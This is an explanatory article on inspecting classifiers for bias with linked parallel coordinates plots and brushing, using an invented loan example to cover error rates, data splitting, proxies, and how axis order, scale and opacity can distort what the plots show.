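# Inspecting a classifier with interactive plots: parallel coordinates, brushing and the limits of finding bias by eye

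## What classifiers, brushing and parallel coordinates are

A classifier is a model that assigns each case to a class. Banks use classifiers to decide which loan applications to accept, and mail services use them to filter spam. One way to study a classifier is to show its inputs, outputs and mistakes in several plots on one screen and explore them by hand. When the analyst drags the mouse over a range of values in one plot, the software highlights the same cases in the others. Statisticians call this selection "brushing" and the connected plots "linked views". Parallel coordinates plots suit this work because they have one vertical axis for each column of the data, so an analyst can see and brush many columns at once. People use brushing and parallel coordinates together to see where a classifier's decisions change and to look for groups of people on whom it makes more mistakes.

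### From inputs to a decision

Take an invented lender whose classifier has three inputs: an applicant's yearly income in thousands, her debts as a share of that income, and the number of years she has held her job. The classifier first adds these up with weights:

z = 0.04 × income − 4 × debt + 0.1 × years

It then converts the sum z into a score between 0 and 1 with the logistic function, score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). One applicant earns 30,000, owes 45% of a year's income and has been in her job for two years. Her sum is 1.2 − 1.8 + 0.2 = −0.4, which gives a score of 0.40. The lender reads this as an estimated 40% chance that she would repay.

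To turn a score into a decision, the lender picks a threshold, the lowest score it will accept. *Score Functions, Calibration, and Fairness*, an online chapter, describes 0.5 as a common threshold, and at 0.5 the classifier refuses the applicant. A lender with more money to lend, or less fear of losing it, could set the threshold at 0.35 and accept her without changing anything else in the model.

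The score equals 0.5 exactly when z is 0, so we can calculate what would have changed the answer. With the same debts and years in the job, she would need an income of 40,000. With the same income, she would need either debts of 35% or six years in the job instead of two. Each of these points lies on the decision boundary, the set of inputs at which the classifier's answer changes from one class to the other. For this formula, the boundary is a flat plane through the three-dimensional space of income, debt and years.

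Few classifiers in use have a boundary that can be written down so briefly. A model that averages hundreds of decision trees has a boundary full of steps and corners, and with forty inputs it lies in a forty-dimensional space. Wickham and Cook describe such boundaries as high-dimensional and perhaps non-linear in *classifly*, a software package for exploring classifiers. An analyst has to infer where such a boundary lies from cases on either side of it, and can use plots to do so.

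### Errors, base rates and bias

To see how good its decisions are, the lender needs applicants whose outcomes it knows. Suppose it has 100 of them, and suppose too (this is a luxury real lenders lack) that it knows what every one of them would have done with a loan. If repayment is the positive class, a yes-or-no decision has four possible outcomes:

| | Classifier accepts | Classifier refuses | Total |
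|---|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 45 true positives | 15 false negatives | 60 |
| Would not repay | 8 false positives | 32 true negatives | 40 |

The false negative rate is the share of truly positive cases that the classifier rejects. Here it refuses 15 of 60 good payers, or 25%. The false positive rate is the share of truly negative cases that it accepts, here 8 of 40, or 20%. The base rate is the share of a group that is truly positive, which is 60% among these hundred applicants and does not depend on the classifier.

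Of the 47 people the classifier refuses, 15 would have repaid, which is 32%. People often confuse this share with the false negative rate, which divides the same 15 by everyone who would have repaid. Some credit datasets code default instead of repayment as the positive class, and then the false negative rate and the false positive rate swap names.

Moving the threshold trades one type of error against the other. If the lender raises it from 0.5 to 0.6, some acceptances become refusals and no refusals become acceptances, so the false negative rate cannot fall and the false positive rate cannot rise. In their explanatory page *Attacking discrimination with smarter machine learning*, Wattenberg, Viégas and Hardt treat the choice of threshold as critical to discrimination because the same threshold can affect groups very differently.

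An overall error rate can hide differences between groups. Suppose the 60 good payers are split equally between groups A and B, and the classifier refuses 3 of the 30 in A and 12 of the 30 in B. The false negative rate is 10% in A and 40% in B, but 25% overall. Bias in a classifier is a systematic difference between groups of people in how it treats them or in the errors it makes on them. A systematic gap would appear again with new applicants, so a gap in one batch of a hundred is at most evidence of bias.

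Gaps of this size also occur in real systems. *FAIRVIS* (Cabrera, Epperson and colleagues, 2019) describes the Gender Shades study, in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial systems that classify gender from photographs of faces. Overall accuracy was around 90%, but it was nearly 100% on lighter-skinned men and as low as 65% on darker-skinned women. Anyone who looked at sex alone or skin colour alone would have missed most of that gap.

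Some writers include a moral judgement in the definition. *De-biasing Classifiers with Themis-ml*, a tutorial from the Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT), counts a model as discriminatory if its predictions systematically benefit one social group over another. Bias as defined above covers errors as well as benefits and leaves open whether a gap between groups is unjust or unlawful. Making those judgements requires choosing a measure of fairness, and the common measures cannot all be satisfied together when base rates differ between groups.

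Statisticians use a similar phrase, selection bias, for a fault in the data, where the cases in a sample differ systematically from the population because of how they got into the sample. The problem is severe for real lenders, who see repayment only from the people they accepted and not from the people they turned away who would have repaid. Selection bias can produce bias in a classifier, and Cabrera and colleagues list unrepresentative training data among the causes of unequal performance. But a classifier trained on a representative sample may still err more on one group, for instance because its form is too simple for the relationship between income and repayment in that group.

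### One applicant on four axes, and a brush

A scatterplot shows two columns of data. The lender wants to see at least four together, the three inputs and the score, and plotting every pair would take six scatterplots. Ten columns would take 45. *The plane with parallel coordinates* (Inselberg, 1985) proposed a plot that needs only one more axis for each new column. The axes are copies of the number line placed side by side, one unit apart, and each case is a connected line that meets every axis at the case's value for that column.

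If the income axis runs from 0 to 100,000, the debt axis from 0 to 100%, the axis for years in the job from 0 to 20 and the score axis from 0 to 1, the refused applicant's values sit at 0.30, 0.45, 0.10 and 0.40 of the way up. In Inselberg's terms, her line has its corners at (0, 0.30), (1, 0.45), (2, 0.10) and (3, 0.40). It rises a little, falls almost to the bottom of the plot and rises again. A second applicant has an income of 60,000, debts of 20%, eight years in the job and a score of 0.92. His line crosses hers twice, once between income and debt and once between debt and years. The slanting segments only join each applicant's values, so a point between two axes does not represent a value. What the crossings show about the relation between two columns depends on the order and scale of the axes.

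A parallel coordinates plot with a hundred lines is hard to read, and brushing makes it usable. A brush is a selection that the analyst makes by dragging over part of a plot. A range brush selects the cases whose value on one axis lies in an interval. *Situated Brushing and Linking in Virtual and Augmented Reality* (2026) distinguishes brushing, which selects the data of interest, from linking, which highlights related data in the other views.

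Suppose the lender's analyst has the parallel coordinates plot on the left of her screen and, on the right, a bar chart with one bar for each of the four outcomes in the table above. She presses the mouse on the debt axis at 40% and drags up to 50%. Of the hundred rows in the data, the software marks those with debt in that interval, then redraws both plots with the marked rows in a strong colour and the rest in grey. On the left, twenty lines stand out, including the line of the applicant with debts of 45%. On the right, part of each bar is coloured. The analyst counts ten people in the brush who would have repaid, and the classifier refused six of them. That is a false negative rate of 60%, against 25% for all applicants.

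She can then slide the brush down to the 20–30% interval and watch the coloured parts of the bars shrink and grow as it moves. This takes a few seconds. To get the same counts from a table, she would have to write a query for each interval, and she would probably try fewer intervals.

### Where the techniques came from

Friendly (2007), in *A.-M. Guerry's Moral Statistics of France*, calls an 1833 chart by André-Michel Guerry the first known parallel coordinate plot. Guerry, a French lawyer who had left his practice to study crime statistics, ranked crimes by how common they were at different ages. He placed the ranked lists side by side and joined each crime's positions with a coloured line. The plate on crimes against persons has seven age groups, according to *The Birth of Data*, and parricide rises through the lists to reach its highest rank in the group aged 60 to 70.

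Other histories start later. *A grammar of graphics framework for generalized parallel coordinate plots* (2020) gives the two usual candidates for inventor, Henry Gannett, who charted the ranks of American states in 1880, and Maurice d'Ocagne in 1885. Inselberg, who was working at IBM in Los Angeles, believed in 1985 that his method was new apart from a superficial resemblance to nomography, the craft of drawing charts for doing calculations. D'Ocagne was the main developer of nomography. The histories differ partly because they disagree about what counts as parallel coordinates. Guerry connected ranks in a table, while Inselberg had a coordinate system with theorems about it, and he cared more about geometry and algorithms than about data. Edward Wegman brought the plot into data analysis in 1990.

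Brushing has a separate history. In the 1970s Fisherkeller, Friedman and Tukey built PRIM-9, a system for looking at data with many columns, in which the user could select a region of the display, though they did not call this brushing. Hurley (2000) dates the first brushing methods to work by Newton and McDonald in the late 1970s and early 1980s, and credits Becker and Cleveland with developing them into a toolkit in 1987. Their brush was a rectangle that the analyst moved over one panel in a grid of scatterplots, and the selected points changed in every panel as it moved. In a later review with Wilks, Becker and Cleveland wrote that any such method must change the graph fast enough to keep up with the analyst's hand.

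Brushing and parallel coordinates were combined in the 1990s. In *Creating and Manipulating N-Dimensional Brushes*, Ward described XmdvTool, a free program that showed the same data in scatterplots, parallel coordinates and two other displays, with one brush shared by all four. Ward defined the brush as a set of ranges, one for each column. The program shaded these ranges in the parallel coordinates display, and the user could drag their edges up and down, one axis at a time. The range brush in the loan example is this kind of brush with a range on only one column.

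These programs were for looking at data, but they can also be used to look at a model by adding its predictions as extra columns. In *Visualizing statistical models*, Wickham, Cook and Hofmann recommend displaying a model in the space of its data, so that the analyst sees the predictions and the cases together. Several machine learning systems took a similar approach in the 2010s. ModelTracker displayed a model's behaviour on sample cases next to its performance figures, Uber's Manifold compared two models, and Prospector let the user change an input and see how the prediction changed.

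*The What-If Tool* (Wexler, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2019) describes a tool built at Google for general use. It needs only a trained model and some data, with no access to the model's internals. The user can position, group and colour the cases by any input, by the prediction or by whether the prediction was right. Wattenberg and Viégas were part of the team, and the tool grew partly out of their earlier work with Hardt on thresholds. FairVis, built by Cabrera and colleagues in the same year, focuses on groups of people. It has one view for choosing groups, others for comparing their error rates, and a list of suspicious groups that the software proposes.

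Wexler and colleagues describe studying groups defined by several features as one of the What-If Tool's main purposes, while Cabrera and colleagues write that the tool does not let users explore bias against such groups. Both claims can be right if taken narrowly, because a user can split the cases by two features and colour them by error, but has to think of the two features first.

The approach is still used for newer kinds of model. *Cluster-Based Random Forest Visualization and Interpretation* (2025) links views of a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees. When an analyst selects misclassified cases, the linked views show only the rules that led to them. *ProbeScout* (2026) puts the scores inside an image search model on parallel axes. An analyst searching for Hyundai hatchbacks can brush high values for "Hyundai" and low values for "hatchback", and a linked gallery then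 shows near misses, such as Hyundai sedans.

The developers of these systems differ in how much they claim for them. Wexler and colleagues report that users discovered surprising facts about systems they had often already analysed with other tools. The worked example in FairVis is more cautious. A user compares false positive rates for African-American and Caucasian men, finds a gap far larger than the difference in base rates, and suspects that the model merits further inquiry. The lender's analyst is in much the same position. She knows that the classifier refused six of ten people. She would be making a further claim if she said that it would refuse most good payers with debts between 40% and 50% next year, and another if she explained why. Which of these conclusions does such an exploration support?

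## Choosing the data and the columns to plot

The answer an analyst gets from a plot depends partly on choices she makes before drawing it, so she should start by writing down her question. A good example is "Among applicants who would repay, does the classifier refuse a larger share of group B than of group A?" This specifies the people, the measure (the false negative rate) and the comparison, so she knows she needs columns for the true label, the decision and the group. "Is the classifier biased?" is too vague for her to work out what to plot. If she asked instead how much debt an applicant with an income of 30,000 can carry before the classifier refuses the application, she would need the inputs and the score, but not the group or the true label.

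Analysts also find things they were not looking for, which is a good reason to use interactive plots. If they write down their question first, they can later tell the patterns they set out to find from the unexpected ones, which need more checking.

### The loan applicants

The hundred applicants used so far are too few for this question. They include only 30 good payers from group B, and a brush on debt would leave just a handful of those. From here on, the lender has 2,000 applicants. The example and all its figures are still invented.

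| | Would repay | Would not repay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 900 | 600 | 1,500 |
| Group B | 300 | 200 | 500 |
| Both | 1,200 | 800 | 2,000 |

The base rate is 60% in both groups, so if the classifier accepts A more often than B, the reason cannot be that A has a larger share of good payers. The classifier is the same as before. It uses income, debt and years in the job, but not the group, and its threshold is 0.5. The lender again knows whether each applicant would have repaid a loan.

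### Why training data mislead, and why to split the rest

The 2,000 applicants are held out, which means that the lender did not use their records to fit the classifier. A flexible model can nearly memorise its training cases, and then it makes so few errors on any group that no gap between groups is visible. Held-out records avoid this problem, though training data would be easier to get and is usually more plentiful.

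In *Technical Challenges for Training Fair Neural Networks* (2021), Cherepanova, Nanda and colleagues trained a neural network to recognise five conditions in chest X-rays and compared its AUC for men and women. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a random patient with a condition a higher score than a random patient without it. For lung consolidation, the AUC was 0.996 for both sexes on the training images, but 0.896 for men and 0.808 for women on the test images.

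That gap of 0.088 is weaker evidence than it looks, because the test set had only 234 images. On another held-out set of roughly 45,000 images, the gap was 0.006, but the AUC was only about 0.68 for each sex. A plot of the training errors would have shown a nearly perfect model.

Training data can also hide a gap between groups when the developers trained the model to shrink that gap. In *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2025), Laakom, Chen and colleagues trained models on COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants, with and without three methods that penalise differences in how a model treats men and women. With every method, the models treated the sexes less equally on new data than on the training data, especially when there were few training cases. Some of the penalties doubled this difference between training and new data. *FRAPPE* (2023) reports an extreme case on census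 data, where only 0.1% of the training cases had group labels. As training went on, the gap in false positive rates vanished on the training data but kept growing on the test data.

The lender's model is a weighted sum of three inputs, so it can memorise very little. Cherepanova and colleagues accept that overfitting is not a serious problem for such classical models. But an analyst often does not know how flexible a model is, and held-out data are the safer choice either way. She should also check which data she is viewing. *Boxer* (2020), for example, a system for comparing classifiers, can show the training data, the testing data or both.

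Held-out data can also mislead an analyst who finds a pattern and confirms it on the same cases. Gleicher, Yu and Chen (2022), in *Trinary Tools for Continuously Valued Binary Classifiers*, compare this to overfitting, because the user draws conclusions that hold only for that test set. The analyst can avoid this by randomly dividing the held-out data, before looking at any of it, into an exploration sample, where she searches for patterns, and a confirmation sample, which she uses once to test what she found. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) allows any use of the exploration sample but forbids looking directly at the confirmation sample. Even a quick glance at a plot of the confirmation sample breaks this rule, because what she notices may influence which pattern she tests.

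A purely random split of the data can leave one part with too few members of a small group, so CBoxer, the version of Boxer that Gleicher and colleagues describe, also offers stratified sampling, which keeps the proportions of chosen groups equal in both parts. All the records of one person should also go in the same part. Cherepanova and colleagues did this with photographs of faces, so that nobody in their test set had appeared in training. A lender whose customers sometimes apply twice should do the same.

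How much data to put in each part is less settled. *Planning for gold* (2024), on studies that compare matched people, favours a smaller sample for planning and a larger one for the final analysis. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) did the opposite, using 80% of its data to find groups and 20% to test them. The method in *Optimal Sample Splitting for Observational Studies* (2026) tries every percentage from 1 to 99 on simulated data and picks the one with the best chance of detecting real effects.

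The main objection to splitting the data is that tests on smaller samples miss more real differences. *Controlling False Discoveries During Interactive Data Exploration* (2016) gives an example with 500 records from each of two populations, whose means differ by 1 and whose standard deviation is 4. A test on all the records has about a 99% chance of detecting the difference, compared with 87% for a test on half of them. That loss of power seems acceptable for a group of 500, but it may be too large for a group of 40, in which case it is more honest to report the pattern as unconfirmed.

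In the loan example, the 2,000 applicants are the exploration sample. The lender keeps a confirmation sample in a separate file, which the analyst doesn't open until she has a pattern to test.

### The columns

Linked views need one table with a row for each case. da Silva, Cook and Lee (2017), in *Interactive Graphics for Visually Diagnosing Forest Classifiers in R*, put the original data and the model's outputs side by side in such a table, and their software uses the row's identifier to find the same case in every plot. For the lender, the row of the applicant from the previous section might look like this, with the last three values filled in for illustration:

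| Column | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 30,000 | application form |
| Debt | 45% | application form |
| Years in the job | 2 | application form |
| Score | 0.40 | classifier |
| Decision | refuse | score and threshold |
| True label | would repay | known outcome |
| Error | false negative | decision compared with true label |
| Group | B | records that the classifier does not use |

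The decision follows from the score, but both are worth keeping. The lender refuses applicants who score 0.49 and 0.02 alike, but lowering its threshold slightly would change only the first decision. The error column should hold all four outcomes, because labelling decisions only "right" or "wrong" groups good payers whom the classifier refused with bad payers whom it accepted.

The plot doesn't need an axis for every column in the table. In *Parallel coordinates*, part of the dataset exploration tool DebiAI, the user ticks the columns to draw and separately chooses a column to colour the lines by. An analyst with forty inputs would draw the few relevant to her question and keep the others available.

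### What the colour stands for

The choice of colour determines what the plot shows, and it is easy to get wrong because the lines stay in the same places whichever column sets the colour. Of the earlier hundred applicants, 60 would repay, and the classifier accepted 45 of these and 8 of the other 40. If the analyst colours the lines by true label, 60 are blue and 40 are red, and the plot shows which kinds of applicant repay in the data. If she colours them by decision, 53 are blue and 47 are red, and the plot shows which kinds of applicant the model accepts. If she colours them by error, 77 lines have the colour for correct decisions and 23 have the colour for wrong ones, and the plot shows where the model and the data disagree.

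Suppose she colours the 2,000 applicants by true label, titles the plot "Loan classifier" and sends it to a manager. On the group axis he sees the same mix of blue and red lines at A and at B, and concludes that the classifier treats the two groups alike. But the mix is the same because 60% of each group would repay, and the plot would look the same even if the classifier refused everyone in group B. He could make the opposite mistake on the income axis. If most of the lines at the bottom are red, he may say that the classifier turns down people with low incomes, when he has only seen that they repay less often.

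Colouring by error can also hide differences between groups. Gleicher and colleagues examined a classifier for heart disease that could answer "unsure" as well as yes or no. Its errors were spread evenly across the sexes, but it was far more likely to be unsure about men. An analyst who coloured only by error would have missed that, so it helps to switch between colouring by decision and by error, which the What-If Tool of Wexler and colleagues allows.

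A point's position can also show one of these columns. In one display by da Silva and colleagues, a point's height shows how often the trees in a forest voted for a class, and its colour shows the true class. In their plot of data on two crab species, a few males of the blue species appear high in the panel for blue females, so readers can see the confusion without an error column.

Colouring by label or by error also assumes that the labels are right, and labels can themselves be biased.

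### When the group is not in the data

The analyst needs the group column to compare the groups, even though the classifier never uses it. If the lender's file lacks that column, she cannot tell what share of the people in a brushed range comes from A or B. In the earlier example, the classifier refused 10% of the good payers in A and 40% of those in B. If no other column differed between the groups, any large enough brush would show a refusal rate of about 25% among good payers, which would hide the bias.

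Usually some column does differ between the groups. Suppose the 60 good payers live in two districts of 30 each, and 24 of the 30 in the north belong to B, compared with 6 of the 30 in the south. If the refusal rates within each group are the same in both districts, the classifier refuses about 34% of good payers in the north (24 × 0.4 + 6 × 0.1 = 10.2 of 30) and 16% in the south. District is then a proxy, a column that carries information about a group attribute the model does not use directly. The analyst sees an 18-point gap between districts, but nothing on her screen shows that it is related to the 30-point gap between the groups.

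Between 2012 and 2023, the Dutch agency that pays student grants used a simple rule to flag students who might be falsely claiming to live away from their parents. The rule used the type of education, the student's age and the distance to the parents' address. Holstege and colleagues report that it contributed to indirect discrimination against students with a non-European migration background, and that this went unnoticed for over ten years.

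They then sorted the students of 2014 into clusters, using only the rule's three inputs and its decisions. They could not use errors because the agency had checked the truth for only 3,179 students. In one cluster the rule marked 50% of students as high risk, compared with 3% and 19% in the other two. Some difference was inevitable because the rule computes its mark from the same three inputs. To link the clusters to migration, they used the national statistics office's counts of students' origins for combinations of those inputs. An estimated 41% of students in the high-risk cluster had a non-European background, compared with 10% and 17% in the others.

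Group columns are often missing for ordinary reasons. Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, lists institutions that never collected them, people who decline to answer and records that contradict each other. The law can also restrict collection. *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements* (2026) notes that the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act originally restricted lenders from collecting demographic data, to prevent deliberate discrimination. In 2013 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the US regulator, therefore estimated race from names and places of residence to look for disparities in car loans. An analyst can similarly add an estimated group column, but she should label it as an estimate. Errors in the estimates usually shrink the visible gap between groups, just as the districts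 did.

### Images and text

This approach only works if a person can interpret the inputs. A classifier receives an image as a grid of pixel values, and an axis for the brightness of one pixel would be useless. Sivaraman, Li and Perer (2025) make the same point about single words in *Divisi*, a paper on a tool for finding subgroups. For such data, the analyst can still plot the score, decision, label and error, but has to find something to replace the input columns.

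Metadata are the simplest substitute. CelebA, the collection of face photographs that Cherepanova and colleagues used, has labels for age, gender and details such as eyeglasses and hats. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (2025) offers a way to choose among such attributes by measuring how well each one alone predicts the label and how detectable it is in the data. Attributes that rank high on both are good candidates for an axis, though an expert has to decide whether each is a real sign of disease or a flaw in the dataset. But metadata contain only what somebody thought to record. If dim light causes the errors and nobody recorded the lighting, the errors will look scattered.

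An analyst can also compute descriptors from the inputs themselves. Sivaraman and colleagues did this with a dataset of about 38,000 prompts for language models and 145,000 responses. Each row holds a prompt, two responses and a label for whether each response was safe. They grouped the words in the prompts by similarity of meaning, kept the top 5,000 groups, and made each group a column that records whether a prompt contains any of its words. One column covers "phishing", "ddos" and "botnet", and another covers quantifiers such as "any" and "some". Both responses were unsafe in 84% of the rows whose prompts contained words from both a law-enforcement group and a group for "law". The figure was 80% for the law-enforcement words alone and 52% for "law" alone.

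These columns are readable, but they drop word order and context, so a request to write a phishing email and a request to report one get the same mark. The researchers could recover some of this by reading the matching prompts. They warn that the choice and grouping of words can greatly affect how meaningful the resulting subgroups are. A plot with 5,000 axes is unreadable, so software has to pick out a few columns first. In the terms used above, "both responses unsafe" is a label, and no classifier was predicting it, so there was no error to colour by.

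Concept scores, a third substitute, are a model's estimates of how strongly something is present in an image, like the "Hyundai" and "hatchback" scores in ProbeScout. They need no hand labelling, but a low score can mean either that the car is not a hatchback or that the model failed to recognise one. If the model fails more often on photographs of one group of people, a brush on high scores will leave out some of that group's cases, and any error rate the analyst reads from the brush will be inaccurate. Keeping the original images beside the plot helps her notice this, and the What-If Tool can draw each case as a thumbnail.

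## Drawing and reading a parallel coordinates plot

After choosing the columns, the analyst chooses the order of the axes, the direction and scale of each one, the spacing between them, and the opacity of the lines. Most software sets these by default. Any of these settings can create a pattern that is not in the data or hide one that is, and the reason is easiest to see with only two axes.

### What crossing lines show

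If the axis for a column x1 is at horizontal position 0 and the axis for a column x2 is at position 1, the segment that joins a case's two values has height (1 − t) · x1 + t · x2 at horizontal position t.

Suppose that every case lies on the line x2 = m · x1 + b. Substituting this into the height gives

height = x1 · (1 − t · (1 − m)) + t · b

The first term is zero when t = 1/(1 − m). There, all the segments have the same height regardless of x1, so they meet at the point (1/(1 − m), b/(1 − m)). *Angle-Uniform Parallel Coordinates* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) derives the same formula by finding where the segments for two cases on the line intersect. A line in a scatterplot therefore becomes a point in a parallel coordinates plot, just as a point in a scatterplot becomes a line.

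If three applicants' incomes are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 of the way up the income axis and their debts are 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 of the way up the debt axis, then m is −1 and b is 0.8, and their lines meet at (0.5, 0.4), halfway between the axes. If their debts were 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 instead, m would be 0.5 and b would be 0.2, and the lines would meet at (2, 0.4), one axis-spacing to the right of the debt axis. That point is well beyond the edge of the plot, so a reader would see three lines drawing slightly closer together.

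| Slope m | Where the lines meet | What the reader sees |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | Between the axes | An X |
| 0 | On the right axis | A fan closing to a point |
| Between 0 and 1 | To the right of both axes | Lines that draw together |
| Exactly 1 | Nowhere | Parallel lines |
| Above 1 | To the left of both axes | Lines that spread apart |

This is why a negative correlation looks like an X and a positive one like a band of nearly parallel lines. Real data scatter around a line, so the plotted lines cross in a narrow waist instead of at a single point. Where the waist falls depends on the slope, and how narrow it is depends on the strength of the correlation. The same formula lets an analyst read a decision boundary from crossing points, as a later section explains.

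Two applicants' lines cross between the income and debt axes exactly when the one with the higher income has the lower debt. If income and debt are unrelated, this happens for about half of all pairs. Forty applicants form 780 pairs, so their lines would cross about 390 times. Crossings therefore indicate a negative correlation only when well over half of the pairs cross. If c is the share of pairs that cross, 1 − 2c is Kendall's tau, a standard measure of correlation that runs from −1 to 1.

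### Axis order

The segments between two neighbouring axes show only the relation between those two columns. A plot with N axes has N − 1 neighbouring pairs out of N(N − 1)/2 possible pairs, so a plot with ten axes shows only 9 of 45 relations directly. The lender's plot, with its axes in the order income, debt, years in the job, score, shows three pairs out of six. The analyst can see how the score varies with years in the job, but not how it varies with income or debt. If applicants with low incomes tend to have high debts, the segments between those two axes cross in an X. If she drags the axis for years in the job between them, the X disappears and she may see only a tangle of lines on each side of the moved axis.

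Ten axes can be ordered in about 3.6 million ways, too many to try. Thill's blog post *Visualizing High-Dimensional Data Using Parallel Coordinates* describes a method that puts every pair of columns side by side in about N/2 plots, or five for ten columns. The lender needs two plots, and the second could order the axes as debt, score, income, years in the job, which shows the three pairs that the first leaves out.

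Software can also choose the order of the axes. In *Evaluating Reordering Strategies for Cluster Identification in Parallel Coordinates*, Blumenschein, Zhang and colleagues (2020) collected 32 automatic strategies from 18 papers and found no earlier experiment that had compared orderings with readers. They ran one, asking 31 students to mark clusters, or groups of similar cases, in plots with eight axes. Some plots put similar columns side by side, which keeps the lines fairly flat, and others put dissimilar columns side by side, which makes the lines zigzag. A score of 1 meant a student had marked exactly the cases in the true clusters.

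Many earlier strategies place similar axes next to each other, but placing dissimilar axes together worked better once the researchers had added stray lines. With 300 stray lines, the median score was 0.90 for dissimilar neighbours and 0.79 for similar ones. Without stray lines, the scores hardly differed, and students were faster with similar neighbours. The advantage disappeared on real datasets, where the median score was 0.37 for both orders. The researchers had built the artificial clusters to be compact and to run through all eight columns, and clusters in loan data may not have these properties.

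For the lender's analyst, ordering the axes to suit her question seems more useful than ordering them to show clusters. If she wants to know how debt affects the score, the debt and score axes should be next to each other. Blumenschein and colleagues also cite a study in which readers looked mostly at the centre of the plot, so the centre is a sensible place for that pair.

### Direction and scale

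Inverting an axis changes the sign of the slope. If the debt axis is inverted, the lines for the three applicants with debts of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 end at 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 and cross two thirds of the way between the axes. The near-parallel lines become an X even though the data are the same.

Flipping an axis is useful because people judge negative correlations in these plots much better than positive ones. *Ranking Visualizations of Correlation Using Weber's Law* (Harrison, Yang and colleagues, 2014) therefore suggests that software could flip and rearrange axes to show as many negative correlations as possible. Software can always make the correlations between neighbouring axes negative by going from left to right and flipping each axis whose correlation with the previous one, as drawn, is positive. The drawback is that high values are then at the top of some axes and at the bottom of others,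 so a reader who overlooks a label may mistake a large debt for a small one.

An analyst may also flip an axis to reduce crossings. In the lender's classifier, income and years in the job raise the score and debt lowers it. If she flips the debt axis, higher is better for the applicant on every axis. A strong applicant's line then stays near the top, and the line of an applicant with a single weakness dips once. This makes it easier to follow individual people across the plot, though the X pattern of crossing lines is better for judging how two columns are related.

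Scale causes more trouble than direction because it is less visible. Software usually stretches each axis from the column's smallest value to its largest. The lender's income axis ran from 0 to 100,000. If one applicant with an income of 2 million joins the data, the axis extends to 2 million and everybody else falls in the lowest 5% of it. Blumenschein and colleagues point out that an outlier squeezes the other lines together into something that looks like a cluster. The analyst may then mistake the other applicants for a uniform group of low earners.

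Changing the scale also moves the point where the lines meet. Suppose the debt axis runs from 0 to 50% instead of 0 to 100%. Every height on it doubles, so debts at 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 move to 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0. The slope rises from 0.5 to 1, and three converging lines become parallel. So an analyst who judges the strength of a relation by how parallel the lines look is partly judging the axis limits. Stretching an axis doesn't change whether two lines cross, because the cases stay in the same order.

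One remedy for outliers is to plot each value's percentile, an option in WordBias, a tool for exploring bias in word embeddings. This spreads the lines evenly along each axis, but distances no longer show how much the values differ. Two incomes of 30,000 and 31,000 can land far apart if many applicants earn something in between. A logarithmic axis, or a fixed upper limit with a note of how many cases lie above it, preserves more of the original scale.

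Columns in the same unit need a common scale. Suppose the lender compares two classifiers, one with scores from 0 to 1 and another with scores from 0.4 to 0.6. If the software stretches each axis separately, the two sets of scores look equally spread out. If both axes run from 0 to 1, the analyst can see that the second classifier scores nearly everyone close to the threshold.

### Overplotting and opacity

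The analyst now has 2,000 applicants. On an axis 800 pixels high, that is an average of 2.5 lines per pixel, so lines hide one another. This is called overplotting, and Heinrich, Luo and colleagues (2011) warn in *Evaluation of a Bundling Technique for Parallel Coordinates* that it can happen with only a few thousand cases. If the lines are opaque, what she sees depends on the drawing order. If the software draws group A and then group B, the 500 lines of B cover many of the 1,500 lines of A, and B looks like the larger group. In the opposite order, B may almost vanish.

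Making the lines transparent helps, because places where many lines overlap then look darker. But darkness does not grow in proportion to the number of lines. At 10% opacity, one line covers 10% of the background, ten overlapping lines cover about 65%, and forty cover about 98%. Forty lines therefore look almost the same as two hundred, while a single unusual applicant is barely visible. Transparent lines also look darker where they cross, and a reader may mistake the dark spot for a cluster, as *Slope-Dependent Rendering of Parallel Coordinates to Reduce Density Distortion and Ghost Clusters* (Pomerenke, Dennig and colleagues, 2019) describes. The analyst should try several opacities before trusting a dark band.

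Another option is to plot only a random sample of the cases. Strong patterns usually remain visible, but small groups may not. A sample of 200 from the 2,000 applicants would contain about 50 people from group B, of whom about 30 would repay. A classifier's errors on part of that group, such as its members with high debts, would appear as only a handful of lines.

Software can also draw the density of the lines instead of the lines themselves. Zhang and colleagues note that this can blur small local patterns, and that a sample cannot represent all the data faithfully, so they draw a sample of lines over a density picture of the full dataset. Cui, Strazdins and Wang (2019), in *Confluent-Drawing Parallel Coordinates*, divide each axis into intervals and merge all the cases that run between the same two intervals into one band. A band's width shows its share of the cases, and very thin bands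 can have a different style, such as dashes, so rare combinations stay visible. Because the cases are merged, the analyst can no longer follow a single applicant.

Columns with few values have a related problem. On the group axis, 1,500 lines enter the point for A and 1,500 leave it, and a reader can't tell which ones belong together. Heinrich and colleagues call this the cross-over problem. They replace the straight segments with smooth curves, so a reader can match a line's direction before and after the axis. In their study, 14 people judged correlations equally well from straight lines and from these curves with each cluster's curves pulled together. Even curves are unlikely to help with 1,500 lines through one point. The analyst can avoid the problem by showing the group with colour, or by placing the group axis at the edge of the plot, where no line has to continue.

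### Spacing between the axes

The spacing between axes affects how steep the lines are, and steep lines look denser than flat ones. If two parallel lines are a distance d apart on an axis, the gap between them measured at right angles is d · cos(α), where α is their angle to the horizontal. For lines that rise by half the height of the axes, the gap is 89% of d when the spacing equals the axis height, but 45% of d when the spacing is a quarter of that height, so the same cases seem to form a much tighter group.

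Steep lines can suggest groups in data that have none. Pomerenke and colleagues plotted 200 cases with random values in every column, and two zigzag bands seemed to run through the plot, each switching between high and low values. When they highlighted the lines of one such band between two axes in a similar plot, the lines were spread at random over the other axes. Tall axes and tight spacing make these "ghost clusters", as the researchers call them, more likely. Drawing steep lines thinner, in proportion to cos(α), where α is the line's angle from horizontal, weakened the ghost clusters but didn't remove them. The researchers had not yet tested whether this helps readers. An analyst can check a band the same way, by highlighting its lines between two axes and seeing whether they stay together elsewhere.

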